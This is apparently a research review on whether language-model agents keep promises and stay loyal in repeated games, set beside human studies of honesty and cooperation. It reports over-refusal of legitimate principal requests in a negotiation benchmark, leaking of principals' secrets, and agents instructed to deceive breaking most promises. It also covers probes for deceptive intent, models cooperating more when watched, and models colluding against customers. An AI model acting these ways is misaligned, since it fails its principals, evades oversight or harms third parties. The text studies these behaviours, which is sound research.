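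Other parts of the design, however, suggest that announcements were expected to be truthful. Shi and colleagues asked the agents to rate each other's trustworthiness, with the top rating for players who reliably followed through. Agents gave low ratings to those who broke their announcements. This isn't conclusive, since poker players also keep track of who bluffs.

The mixed groups are a bigger problem for the objection. When one Llama agent announced first in a group with four Claude agents in the diner's dilemma, it earned an average of 0.02 points a round and they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues think this happened because Llama treated announcements as commitments and ordered the cheap dish when the others announced it, while Claude treated them as non-binding. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, did not help Llama. Bluffing is innocent only if the other players know it is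 allowed, and if this explanation is right, Llama did not play as if it knew. However, Llama also broke 55% of its own announcements.

Researchers could test the objection by changing one sentence in the rules, telling some groups that announcements are only moves and others that players expect announcements to be true. If models kept their word much more often in the second case, many of the original failures to do so would have reflected how they understood the game. If they kept it equally often in both, the comparison with poker would be much weaker.

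### Looking inside the model

The finding that most breaks were planned relies on the written plans, and a model's written account of its choice can be wrong. In the one-round experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a motive for an announcement that the researchers had written: "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more."

Researchers can try to avoid this problem by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did this with the Gemma agents that had instructions to deceive. The computer reversed each chosen move with a probability of 10%, so when an agent promised to cooperate and then defected, its partner couldn't tell from the move alone whether the agent had chosen to defect or had chosen to cooperate and had its move reversed.

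They trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell the two cases apart. It scored 1.00, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that counted only words and pairs of words in the agent's private reasoning scored 0.50, though the reasoning may still differ in ways that such counts miss.

It is less clear that the classifier detected what the researchers call deceptive intent. They recorded the activations just before the model stated its move, when it was about to choose defection in the planned breaks and cooperation in the accidents. The classifier may have detected only the coming move, which would look the same in an agent that had promised nothing. There were also only 25 accidents among 1,261 promises, and the agents had been instructed to deceive. To find out whether the internal pattern contributes to the behaviour, the researchers would have to change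 the pattern and see whether the agent acts differently. They leave this for future work.

Lorè and colleagues made a change of this kind, although they were studying steadiness rather than honesty. In the prisoner's dilemma with messages, they removed one component of the activations in Qwen 2.5 7B. The model then changed its move between rounds 70% of the time, up from 6%. They did not remove a random component of the same size for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to the one they chose.

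A classifier that works in one situation may also fail in another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined classifiers meant to detect what a model represents as true. Those trained only on cases where the model complied with its instructions scored near zero when it gave false answers, far worse than guessing. Classifiers trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases scored 1.000. When a model answers truthfully, its answer matches the truth, so a classifier can learn to track the answer by mistake. Internal evidence, like a long record of cooperation, is therefore informative only if it includes cases in which the competing explanations predict different results.

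If honesty were a single trait in a model, one might expect something similar to happen inside the model whenever it deceived. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses whether deception has a consistent mechanism. It gives the example of a program that looks up stored responses to a huge number of situations. Some of those responses might count as strategic deception because of their effects, but they would share no mechanism inside the program. To test for a shared mechanism in these games, one could train a classifier on broken announcements in the El Farol game and try it on the public goods game.

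### Schoolchildren who cheated on some tests

Psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied the same question in people in the 1920s, when they gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. For example, children could change their answers while marking their own tests or exaggerate their results in an athletic contest. Few were honest or dishonest throughout. The correlation between a child's honesty in one kind of situation and another was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depended mostly on the situation.

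In 1968, the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that low correlations of this kind were typical of many supposed traits. Philosophers such as Gilbert Harman and John Doris later used similar evidence to question whether people have character traits in the traditional sense. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) summarises some of the experiments behind this view, known as situationism. For instance, people were more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics reply that the experiments are flawed, or that a trait can include sensitivity to circumstances.

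Another reply is statistical. A single test is a poor measure of a trait, just as a single exam question is a poor measure of knowledge. If any two tests have a correlation of r, then the averages of two sets of k similar tests have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If single tests correlate at 0.2, a child's averages over two sets of nine tests should correlate at 0.69. How a child behaved in one test is a poor guide to how they will behave in the next, but their average over many tests can predict their average over many others quite well. The psychologist Seymour Epstein used this argument to defend the existence of traits.

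A trait in this sense requires only that those who are more honest than others in one situation also tend to be so in the next, even if their rates of honesty change. By this standard, the three models in the ten-round experiment look somewhat more consistent. Claude broke the fewest announcements in four of the six games, and Llama broke the most in five.

In the one-round experiment with nine models, the average correlation across all 15 pairs of games is about 0.15, close to what Hartshorne and May found among schoolchildren. But nine models are far too few for a precise estimate, and the rates partly measure skill. The strongest correlation, 0.93, is between the tragedy of the commons and the weakest link game, where finding the best move takes some arithmetic. Qwen3-30B broke only about 4% of its announcements in the weakest link game, but it usually missed moves that would have helped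 it without hurting anyone. It may have broken so few partly because it did not find a better move.

Asking models about themselves doesn't solve this problem. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models describe their own personalities consistently, but not in ways that reliably predict how they behave in tasks.

### The same standard for people and models

If a changing rate of broken promises shows that a model has no honesty, then the schoolchildren had none either. Doris accepts something close to this for people, since he thinks most people have only "local" traits, such as honesty in a particular kind of situation. The models fit this description well. Whether it had two, three or four partners, Qwen3-30B never broke an announcement in the public goods game but broke at least 75% in the El Farol game. Someone who accepts local traits can call the model honest in the first game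 without expecting it to be honest in the second.

The comparison with children is inexact. Each child took a test once or a few times, so luck and mood may explain some of the inconsistency. Each percentage for Claude, Llama and GPT-5.2 comes from 1,000 decisions, so chance can't explain why Claude broke no announcements in one game and 62% in another. But the six games differ more in their payoffs than two classroom tests do, and many people would also break more announcements when doing so earned a higher payoff. A fair comparison would have people play the same six games, with the same instructions and private plans.

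There may still be a practical reason to ask for more consistency from a model than from a friend. People usually learn the limits of a friend's honesty by seeing them in many situations, and they know from their own lives which temptations are hard to resist. They are less familiar with what leads a model to break its word. For example, few people would have guessed that the agents most likely to break their word about dinner would do so by ordering the cheaper dish.

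## Whether loyalty lasts when it stops paying

A player who cooperates while it pays may be loyal or may only want the points. The sharpest test is therefore to make cooperation stop paying, because loyal and selfish players should then act differently. Experimenters can do this in several ways:

| Change | A loyal player | A player who wants only points |
|---|---|---|
| Both players know which round is the last | Cooperates in it | Defects in it, and perhaps earlier |
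| The game becomes likely to end soon | Keeps cooperating | Defects once δ is too low |
| The partner can no longer punish | Keeps cooperating | Defects |
| Someone else offers a better deal | Stays, unless the offer is much better | Leaves for any better offer |
| A stranger takes the partner's place | Doesn't owe the stranger what it owed the partner | Treats both alike if they are equally likely to cooperate and to punish |

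Few people expect even a loyal friend to make unlimited sacrifices or to keep helping someone who has turned against them. A fair test of loyalty therefore changes the payoff for cooperating while the partner keeps cooperating.

### A known last round

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator in the last round, when nobody can retaliate, and most people do defect. In the repeated games in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, cooperation stayed at around 40% to 60% until the final round, then fell abruptly, though not to zero. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, puts people's usual cooperation rate in the last round at 10% to 20%.

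Some people keep cooperating even when defecting would earn them more. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. For several days, the first defection in a typical game came earlier and earlier, as players tried to defect before their partners did. This shift stopped after about a week. Around 40% of the players never tried to defect first, even though they lost a significant number of points as a result.

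Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, paired five models with each other and with copies of themselves for ten rounds. When they told the models the game would last *at least* ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When they told them it would last *exactly* ten, GPT-5 defected only in the last round, and did so in every game. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated to the end.

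Affonso ran a much larger study, with 25 models and 38 games. The prompts included the number of rounds. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma and public goods.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
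| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

In round 9, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated almost equally often. In round 10, Gemini never cooperated, while Claude cooperated as often as before. Affonso suggests that three of the Claude models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", something worth pursuing for its own sake. The Gemini models fit the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates a loyal one until the end is near. Gemini 3.1 Pro fits it less well, since it was already defecting in most games by round 9.

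A rate of 57% seems to mean that Opus 4.6 was loyal a little more than half the time, but this is probably wrong. The larger models in the study played only against fixed programs, and some of those programs always defect. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If it did the same in round 10, and 59.5% of its partners had cooperated in round 9, it would have cooperated at a rate of

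0.928 × 0.595 + 0.045 × 0.405 = 0.57.

So the approaching end may have made no difference to Opus 4.6. Another result supports this. When the partner was a program that always cooperates, the larger Claude models cooperated in every round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, including the last.

The same problem makes it hard to compare the 57% with the 10% to 20% for people, who played against other people rather than a fixed mixture of programs. Affonso's figures also combine ten games, including the El Farol bar game, where it isn't obvious which choice is cooperative. Each of the larger models met each program only once in each game, so the 57% for Opus 4.6 comes from 41 of 72 games.

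### A shorter future

Cooperating with a grim partner is no longer the better choice when δ falls below a threshold, which is 1/2 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018) had the same people play one set of games with a high δ and another with a low one. People typically cooperated when δ was high and defected when it was low, regardless of which set they played first. But when δ dropped from high to low, they cooperated more than usual for the first few games before adjusting.

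Pal and colleagues tested the models by describing each possible result of the previous round and asking for the next move, 50 times per situation. This gave them the five numbers that make up a policy. They then told the models that the game had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. As this chance rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less often, both in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 returned to cooperation less often after a defection. The change made no difference to Llama 3.3 70B, which always played grim, or to Claude Sonnet 4, which always played Forgiver, a policy that defects only after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected.

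Pal and colleagues count Claude's indifference as a weakness, but a loyal player would be indifferent in the same way. Whether Claude gave anything up depends on its partner. A 50% chance of ending means that δ is 1/2, so with a grim partner, cooperating and defecting pay the same. With a copy of itself, Claude did give up points. A player who always defects on Forgiver earns 5 points, then 1, then 5 again, because Forgiver retaliates for one round and then cooperates. At δ = 1/2 the expected total is

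(5 + 1/2) / (1 − 1/4) = 7.33,

compared with 6 for cooperating throughout.

A clearer test needs a δ well below the threshold. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments in which small models from OpenAI and Google played each other and ten classic programs. The prompt included the chance of the game ending after each round and an instruction to maximise the score. In one tournament this chance was 75%, so games lasted 1.3 rounds on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned to defection, as a player who only wants points should. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating, which hurt it badly among hostile opponents.

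GPT-4o mini's behaviour looks like loyalty, but the game was so short that it had hardly any time to become loyal to anyone. Gemini considered future rounds but did not always weigh them correctly. In an earlier tournament, its stated reasons for one defection included the 25% chance that the game would end after each round. But with those payoffs, a 75% chance of another round is enough to make cooperation worthwhile with a partner who returns it.

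*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also varied δ, from 0.70 to 0.95, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The threshold for those payoffs is 1/3, so cooperation remained worthwhile at every value tested. Six models played each other with instructions to maximise their points. Most did best in games averaging about 13 rounds, where cooperation was also near its peak. Longer games helped some models and hurt others, although a longer future should never make cooperation less attractive. This suggests that changes in a model's cooperation don't always reflect changes in its incentives.

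### Measuring betrayal

Yue and colleagues also report a "betrayal rate" for each model, which is how often it defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round. This measures disloyalty better than a simple count of defections because it excludes immediate retaliation. But it depends only on the previous round, so it can label the wrong player as the betrayer.

One of their sample games shows how. C stands for cooperation and D for defection:

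| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rounds 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | C | D | D | D |
| **DeepSeek** | D | C | D | D |

DeepSeek defected in the first round while Gemini cooperated. Gemini retaliated in the second round while DeepSeek cooperated, and both defected from then on. DeepSeek's betrayal rate in this game is 0%, because the measure can't count a first-round defection and DeepSeek cooperated in round 2, after Gemini's only cooperative move. Gemini's rate is 100%, because it defected in round 3, after DeepSeek's only cooperative move.

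A better measure would count only departures from cooperation that both players had already established, as the 2018 measure of loyalty does. It would also record which player departed first and report separately on rounds in which defecting had the higher payoff.

### A partner who cannot punish

S# exploits partners that always cooperate when it can, since they never punish defection. The larger Claude models in Affonso's study didn't exploit such partners, but they had no evidence that defection would go unpunished, because a player has to defect to see how its partner responds. To test whether the threat of punishment keeps a model loyal, an experimenter would have to tell it beforehand that the partner will cooperate whatever happens.

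Another way to remove punishment is to make a choice anonymous. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small models play single rounds against strangers, each with a public score for past cooperation. Half the time, the prompt said that future partners would see the model's choice, and half the time that nobody would. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated 12 percentage points more when told their choice would be seen. The two ordinary chat models cooperated 4 points more.

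For the reasoning models, then, concern for reputation explains some of the cooperation but probably not most of it, since they cooperated 60% of the time even without information about scores. When nobody would see their choice, they sometimes defected more often against strangers with the highest possible score than against those with the next highest. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models may have been taking advantage of the most trustworthy partners. But the dip in cooperation was small, and the models had no reason to be loyal to strangers.

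### A better offer

Outside the laboratory, loyalty is often tested when someone finds a better option elsewhere, such as a job at a rival firm or a cheaper supplier. Hirschman's account of loyalty, as something that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, is about such choices. But Affonso, Pal and Yue all kept the players in their pairs, so no model could leave for another partner.

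An experimenter could pair a player with a cooperative partner, so that it earns 3 points a round, and then let it switch to a new partner who offers 3.1, then 3.5, then 4. A player who wants only points, and believes the offers, would leave for 3.1, while a loyal one would need more. The offer at which it left would show the strength of its loyalty. The experimenter would also have to make the same offers to players who had only just met their partners, because some players may stay only because they dislike change.

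The nearest thing to this so far is an experiment in which Pal and colleagues raised the reward for defecting. Mutual cooperation paid 10 points, exploiting a cooperator paid 10 + x, mutual defection paid x, and being exploited paid nothing. With a grim partner, the threshold for these payoffs is

δ = ((10 + x) − 10) / ((10 + x) − x) = x/10.

When x is 9, cooperation is worthwhile only if the players can expect at least ten rounds, and the prompt specified only "several". Claude Sonnet 4 still played Forgiver at x = 9. GPT-5 cooperated less as x rose and came close to always defecting at the highest values. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to a version of grim that starts by defecting.

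Claude's steadiness depended on the instructions, however. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected, even after a round of mutual cooperation. GPT-5 and Llama changed much less. A model is hard to call loyal to its partner if one added sentence can end its cooperation, although the model may have taken the sentence as a sign of what its user wanted.

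### A new partner

A loyal player is attached to a particular person, so their behavior should depend on who their partner is. In *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (2022), Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues had some people play long games with one partner and others with a different anonymous partner each round. People with a fixed partner cooperated 56.1% of the time, compared with 28.5% for those whose partners changed.

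Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tried to reproduce this with five small models. None showed a similar drop:

| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 29% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

Falcon 7B's cooperation stayed above 87% with both fixed and changing partners, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners. "Loyal" seems to be the wrong word, at least for Qwen, since it cooperated with everybody. But the two conditions differed in more than whether the partner changed. The model saw a record of earlier rounds only when it had a fixed partner, and the changing partners had no memory. Gao and Raffo appear to have run each condition only once, for 100 rounds.

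Even the drop among people isn't clear evidence of loyalty. A partner you will never meet again can't punish you, so people who want only points would also cooperate less when partners change. To separate loyalty from fear of punishment, a test should use partners the player won't meet again. It could compare the last round with an old partner, after unbroken cooperation, to a single round with a stranger. If the player is more likely to cooperate with the old partner, incentives within the game can't explain the difference.

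Rough figures for people seem to show the opposite. According to Affonso, people cooperate about 37% of the time in a single game with a stranger, compared with 10% to 20% in the last round of a longer game. But the figures come from different experiments, and many pairs have already stopped cooperating by the last round, so they don't show how people treat a partner who has always cooperated.

Loyalty should also depend on how the partner has behaved. Jung and colleagues paired their models in 30-round games with generous programs, which keep cooperation going, and extortionate ones, which are designed to get more than their share. The reasoning models cooperated an average of 29 percentage points more with the generous programs, ranging from 2 points for Olmo 3 7B to 53 for Qwen3 8B. The chat models cooperated slightly less with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. One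 of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was 28 points more likely to cooperate after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. This is closer to an inability to refuse than to loyalty, though a partner could easily confuse the two.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that language models that had got into the habit of breaking a rule together usually continued after the reward for it stopped. When a newcomer replaced one model, the other often kept breaking the rule alone, still without the reward.

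### Other reasons for cooperating at a loss

A player that cooperates when it no longer benefits from doing so isn't necessarily loyal. S# would usually cooperate in a known last round, because it keeps using any expert that earns enough and has no rule that accounts for the game ending. Tit for tat would too, if its partner had cooperated in the previous round. Language models could cooperate at a loss for several other reasons, and testing for each one requires a different comparison.

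Giving up points is a sacrifice only for a player who wants them, and a model may be indifferent to them. The basic prompt in the study by Pal and colleagues described how the models would earn points but didn't instruct them to earn as many as possible. Adding that instruction isn't a good test of loyalty, because it also directs the model to put its own score ahead of its partner. Experimenters could instead make the points useful, for example by letting the model spend them on a task it has to finish. If it still gave them up for an old partner but not for a stranger, indifference would be a poor explanation.

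A model may cooperate in round 10 out of habit, because it has done so nine times already. The people in the study by Arechar and colleagues seem to have carried such a habit from one set of games into the next. An experimenter could test for habit by replacing the partner just before the last round and telling the model. A model acting out of habit would still cooperate with the stranger, whereas loyalty to the old partner would give it no reason to. The larger Claude models stop cooperating when a partner defects, so they aren't acting out of blind habit. But they may have a general habit of returning cooperation, and Affonso's experiment can't distinguish this from loyalty to a particular partner.

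**Failure to reason backward.** Working out that one should defect in round 1 of a ten-round game takes a long chain of reasoning, but defecting in round 10 takes none, because it gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, as Pal and colleagues point out. So a failure to reason backward could explain cooperation in the earlier rounds but not in the last. Models can reason backward only if they know which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through round 15, and its first version compared them with the constant defection that backward reasoning predicts. A correction withdrew the comparison because nobody had told the models when the game would end.

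A model might still fail to see which move would earn more in round 10. An experimenter could check by asking it in a separate conversation. If it answered correctly but cooperated in the game anyway, ignorance would not explain its cooperation. Affonso found that the 25 models differed far less in games of strategic reasoning than in how much they cooperated, which makes ignorance less likely. But Affonso allows that the Claude models may not be inclined to apply such reasoning to cooperation. That would not count against their loyalty, because loyal people often don't work out what they would gain by leaving.

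Poor reasoning can also make a model look less loyal than it is. Qwen3 8B, one of the models in SODE, often defected after calculating the payoffs for a single round. Jung and colleagues reminded it that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. The gap between its cooperation with generous and extortionate programs then grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones.

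Language models that cooperate in the last round may be imitating human text. They learn from text in which people praise loyal friends, and the Claude models often mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Most people in experiments defect in that round, so the models are not simply copying what people do, but they could be copying what people say one should do. To test this, an experimenter could tell the model that most people defect in the last round and consider it fair. A model that was copying people's views should then defect, while a loyal one should at least hesitate if its partner was relying on it to cooperate. A model that learned loyalty from others could still be loyal, since children learn it that way too.

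A model may cooperate because it suspects that researchers are watching. Affonso and Pal replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, and Gao and Raffo used colours, but a model that has read about the prisoner's dilemma could still recognise it from the payoffs. A better test would hide the same choice in ordinary work. For example, two models could share a job over several days, and on the last day one could save effort by leaving the other with the hardest part. If it did its share as reliably as in the game, and gave no sign of suspecting a test, then suspicion would be a less likely explanation for its cooperation.

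## What in the system is loyal, and to whom

If a language model keeps cooperating with an old partner in the last round, and no explanation but loyalty fits, it may still be unclear which part of the system is loyal. The model runs on weights that its developer may replace, follows a prompt that its operator can rewrite, and works from a record of the game that disappears when the game ends. It may also be unclear who benefits, because a program that is loyal to its partner can be working against the person it plays for.

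### Which part has the trait

S#'s honesty came from how it generated messages, and its loyalty came from its rule for selecting experts. A programmer could change either part without changing the other. If the selection rule sometimes picked an expert at random, as EEE's does, S# would still announce the plan it was following but would sometimes abandon a cooperative partner for no reason. If the message generator always announced cooperation, S# would mislead partners while trying to exploit them, but its selection rule would still keep it cooperating with cooperative partners.

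Other systems have more parts that could have the trait:

| What has the trait | What can change it | How far a good record carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Someone rewrites the program | To new games, if the rule reaches a similar policy there |
| Policy the rule has reached | Further learning | Until the policy changes |
| Trained weights | The developer updates the model | To other copies of the same version, if they have similar prompts |
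| Prompt and settings | The operator edits them | To other copies with the same weights, prompt and settings |
| Memory of one run | The run ends | To the end of that run |

If loyalty means attachment to someone in particular, it depends on memory. A new copy of a language model has no information about a partner whom another copy has played for fifty rounds. Its weights may make it likely to become loyal, but only a copy with a record of the game can be loyal to that partner. In Gao and Raffo's experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round whether or not it could see the earlier ones, so its cooperation probably came from its weights and prompt rather than from the record.

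### Loyalty as a number in a prompt

Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, treat loyalty as a number, θ, between 0 and 1. It measures how far a member of a team counts the team's success as their own. For AI agents, they suggest adding part of the teammates' rewards to each agent's own reward. With their default settings, this gives

adjusted reward = own reward + 0.8 × θ × total reward of teammates.

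Suppose an agent can either earn 10 points for itself or help each of four teammates earn 4. At θ = 0.9, helping is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 16 = 11.5 points, so the agent does better by helping. At θ = 0.2, helping is worth only 2.6 points.

Yu and Pant also suggest setting θ through the prompt. For a θ of about 0.9, they tell the agent that 70% of its reward depends on the team and that it should help others even if its own task suffers. For a θ of about 0.2, they tell it to finish its own work and coordinate only when necessary. They calculated the predicted gains in effort by solving equations, not by running language models with these prompts, so 0.9 and 0.2 are not measured values. But prompts can have large effects. A short instruction to deceive made Gemma 3 12B break most of its promises.

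If one paragraph in a prompt can make a model loyal to a team, another can make it loyal to that team's rival. The model follows its prompt just as readily in both cases, which is closer to obedience than to loyalty. A lawyer may similarly work hard for whichever client her firm assigns, and the client may still call her loyal. But she usually stays with the client until the case is over, whereas an operator can edit a model's prompt between rounds.

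### Updates and new versions

An old version of a model may be a good or a very poor guide to how the new version will behave. Affonso found that four of Anthropic's larger models cooperated at almost the same rate, between 69.0% and 71.5%. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3.

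Affonso's figure of a 33-fold decline in cooperation for OpenAI compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model that cooperated 1.5% of the time. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but by the figures above, defection would rise from about 50% to 94%, which is not quite double. That is still a large change for a partner who relied on the older model.

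Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, also compared model versions, by having each model write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. In simulated populations of 12 players, the more successful kinds of strategy spread until only one kind was left. When the three kinds started in equal numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies took over in 49% of runs, the same share an earlier study found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

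The two versions differed more when aggressive players started with eight of the 12 places, with aggressive strategies taking over in 36% of runs for the older model and 12% for the newer one. Two versions can therefore look identical in one test and differ in another. These figures measure how well the strategies a model writes on request do against each other, and the model itself may play differently.

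A partner may not know that a model has changed, because companies sometimes update models without renaming them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) showed how easily a test can miss such a change. Kaplan retrained two small models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and tested, among other things, whether the models would take opportunities to gain more resources than their task required.

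Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%, but with reasoning off, its behaviour steadily worsened as that share grew. A good record with reasoning on may therefore not predict how the same weights behave with reasoning off, and operators often turn reasoning off to save time or money. However, Kaplan caused these changes deliberately, and ordinary updates may have smaller effects.

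### Comparison with a person who changes

A reliable friend of twenty years may also become less reliable after a divorce or a new job, but their friends can usually see the change happening and adjust. An update, however, can replace a model's weights overnight. The old version's record is still some evidence of how the new version will behave, especially if the developer's earlier updates left the same behaviour unchanged, but it is weaker evidence than a friend's twenty-year record.

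A person who changes still owes what they promised before. If someone promises in May to lend a friend money in June and then becomes less generous, the friend has less reason to expect the money but just as much right to it. A person's past therefore creates obligations as well as providing evidence of what they will do, while a model's record of cooperation in earlier games provides only evidence.

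A company may be a closer comparison, because it still has to honour its contracts even if all of its staff leave. Suppose an AI office assistant promises to book a room, and the developer then replaces its weights. The operator could give the new version a record of the promise and instruct it to make the booking. People may disagree about whether the new version owes the booking or only the company does, but the person who asked for the room would get it either way.

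### Loyalty to a principal

In the 2018 experiments, S# was loyal to its partner and represented nobody else. An AI agent usually acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gave it the task, and its partner in the conversation may want something different. An agent selling a car for a client should get her a good price, and it fails her if it does whatever the buyer asks.

In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models in this position. In each scenario, the agent had one channel to its principal and a separate one to a counterparty. Another language model played the counterparty and could not see the principal's instructions. In one example, a seller asks $15,000 for her car. She tells the agent that she would accept $12,000 but asks it not to reveal this. The buyer then asks for her lowest price or threatens to walk away.

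An agent could fail by revealing a secret, giving in to pressure, hinting that the principal was desperate to sell, or putting private information in a document. It could also fail by mishandling other people's confidential information or by refusing reasonable requests from the principal. If such refusals didn't count as failures, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Li and Shi ran 36 scenarios under three conditions. In the first, the prompt had no special rules about loyalty. In the second, it had seven, such as treating the counterparty as a stranger whose claims the agent cannot verify, and keeping the principal's limits private. The third added a tag to each message showing whether the agent was talking to its principal or someone else. GPT-5-mini judged whether the agent had done harm by failing in any of these ways, with Claude Haiku as a second judge.

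| Model | Harm without rules | Harm with rules | Harm with rules and tag | Average over five runs, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 14% | 17% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large | 9% | 6% | 22% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17% | 17% | 0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11% | 9% | 11% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 12% | 14% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus | 11% | 19% | 19% | 18.1% |
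| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 21% | 17% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 20% | 15% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 19% | 22% | 17% | 19.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 43% | 61% | 43% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 76% | 65% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 71% | 71% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 79% | 59% | 75.3% |

The figures for each condition come from a single run, in which one scenario accounts for almost three percentage points, so small differences mean little. The gap between the first nine models and the last three is too large to be chance. The last three mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of cases. They rarely betrayed their principals, leaking secrets in only 3% of cases. The first nine refused legitimate requests in 14% of cases and leaked secrets in 12%.

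The rules made no overall difference to the first nine models, whose average harm rate was about 15.5% with and without them. They raised the average for the last three from 60% to 75%. Li and Shi say that the rules keep Claude Sonnet's harm rate to 19.4%, but this figure averages all three conditions, and Sonnet's rate was 19% without any rules. The tag helped with one problem, which was that agents refused their own principal's requests. In 12 scenarios designed to test this, agents with only the rules refused nine times, and those with the tag refused three times.

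Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills and handle other disputes by phone. The company therefore has an interest in how people measure this kind of loyalty, although the results do little to promote the rules. Human counterparties might also manipulate an agent in ways the simulated ones did not try.

Loyalty to a principal doesn't require lying to the counterparty. An agent can decline to name the seller's lowest price, just as a lawyer can keep a client's secrets, and one of the seven rules is to be firm without making anything up. Training for loyalty may still affect honesty. Li and Shi quote Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, according to which the previous version's training in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Removing this training made the new version more honest,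 but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating, so a principal who had relied on the old version's bargaining would have been worse off in that respect.

### When customers pay for cooperation

Two shops that sell similar goods are in a repeated game much like the prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. If they kept prices high and punished each other for undercutting, they would score well on a measure of loyalty like the 2018 study's. Economists call this collusion, and it makes customers pay higher prices.

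Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple algorithms can learn to do this by trial and error. They had two Q-learning sellers set prices repeatedly, without communicating, and measured the result as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means that the sellers earn as much as a monopoly would. Depending on the settings, Δ came to between 0.7 and 0.9. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a time, and both then gradually returned to high prices. With typical settings, the sellers took about 850,000 periods to settle.

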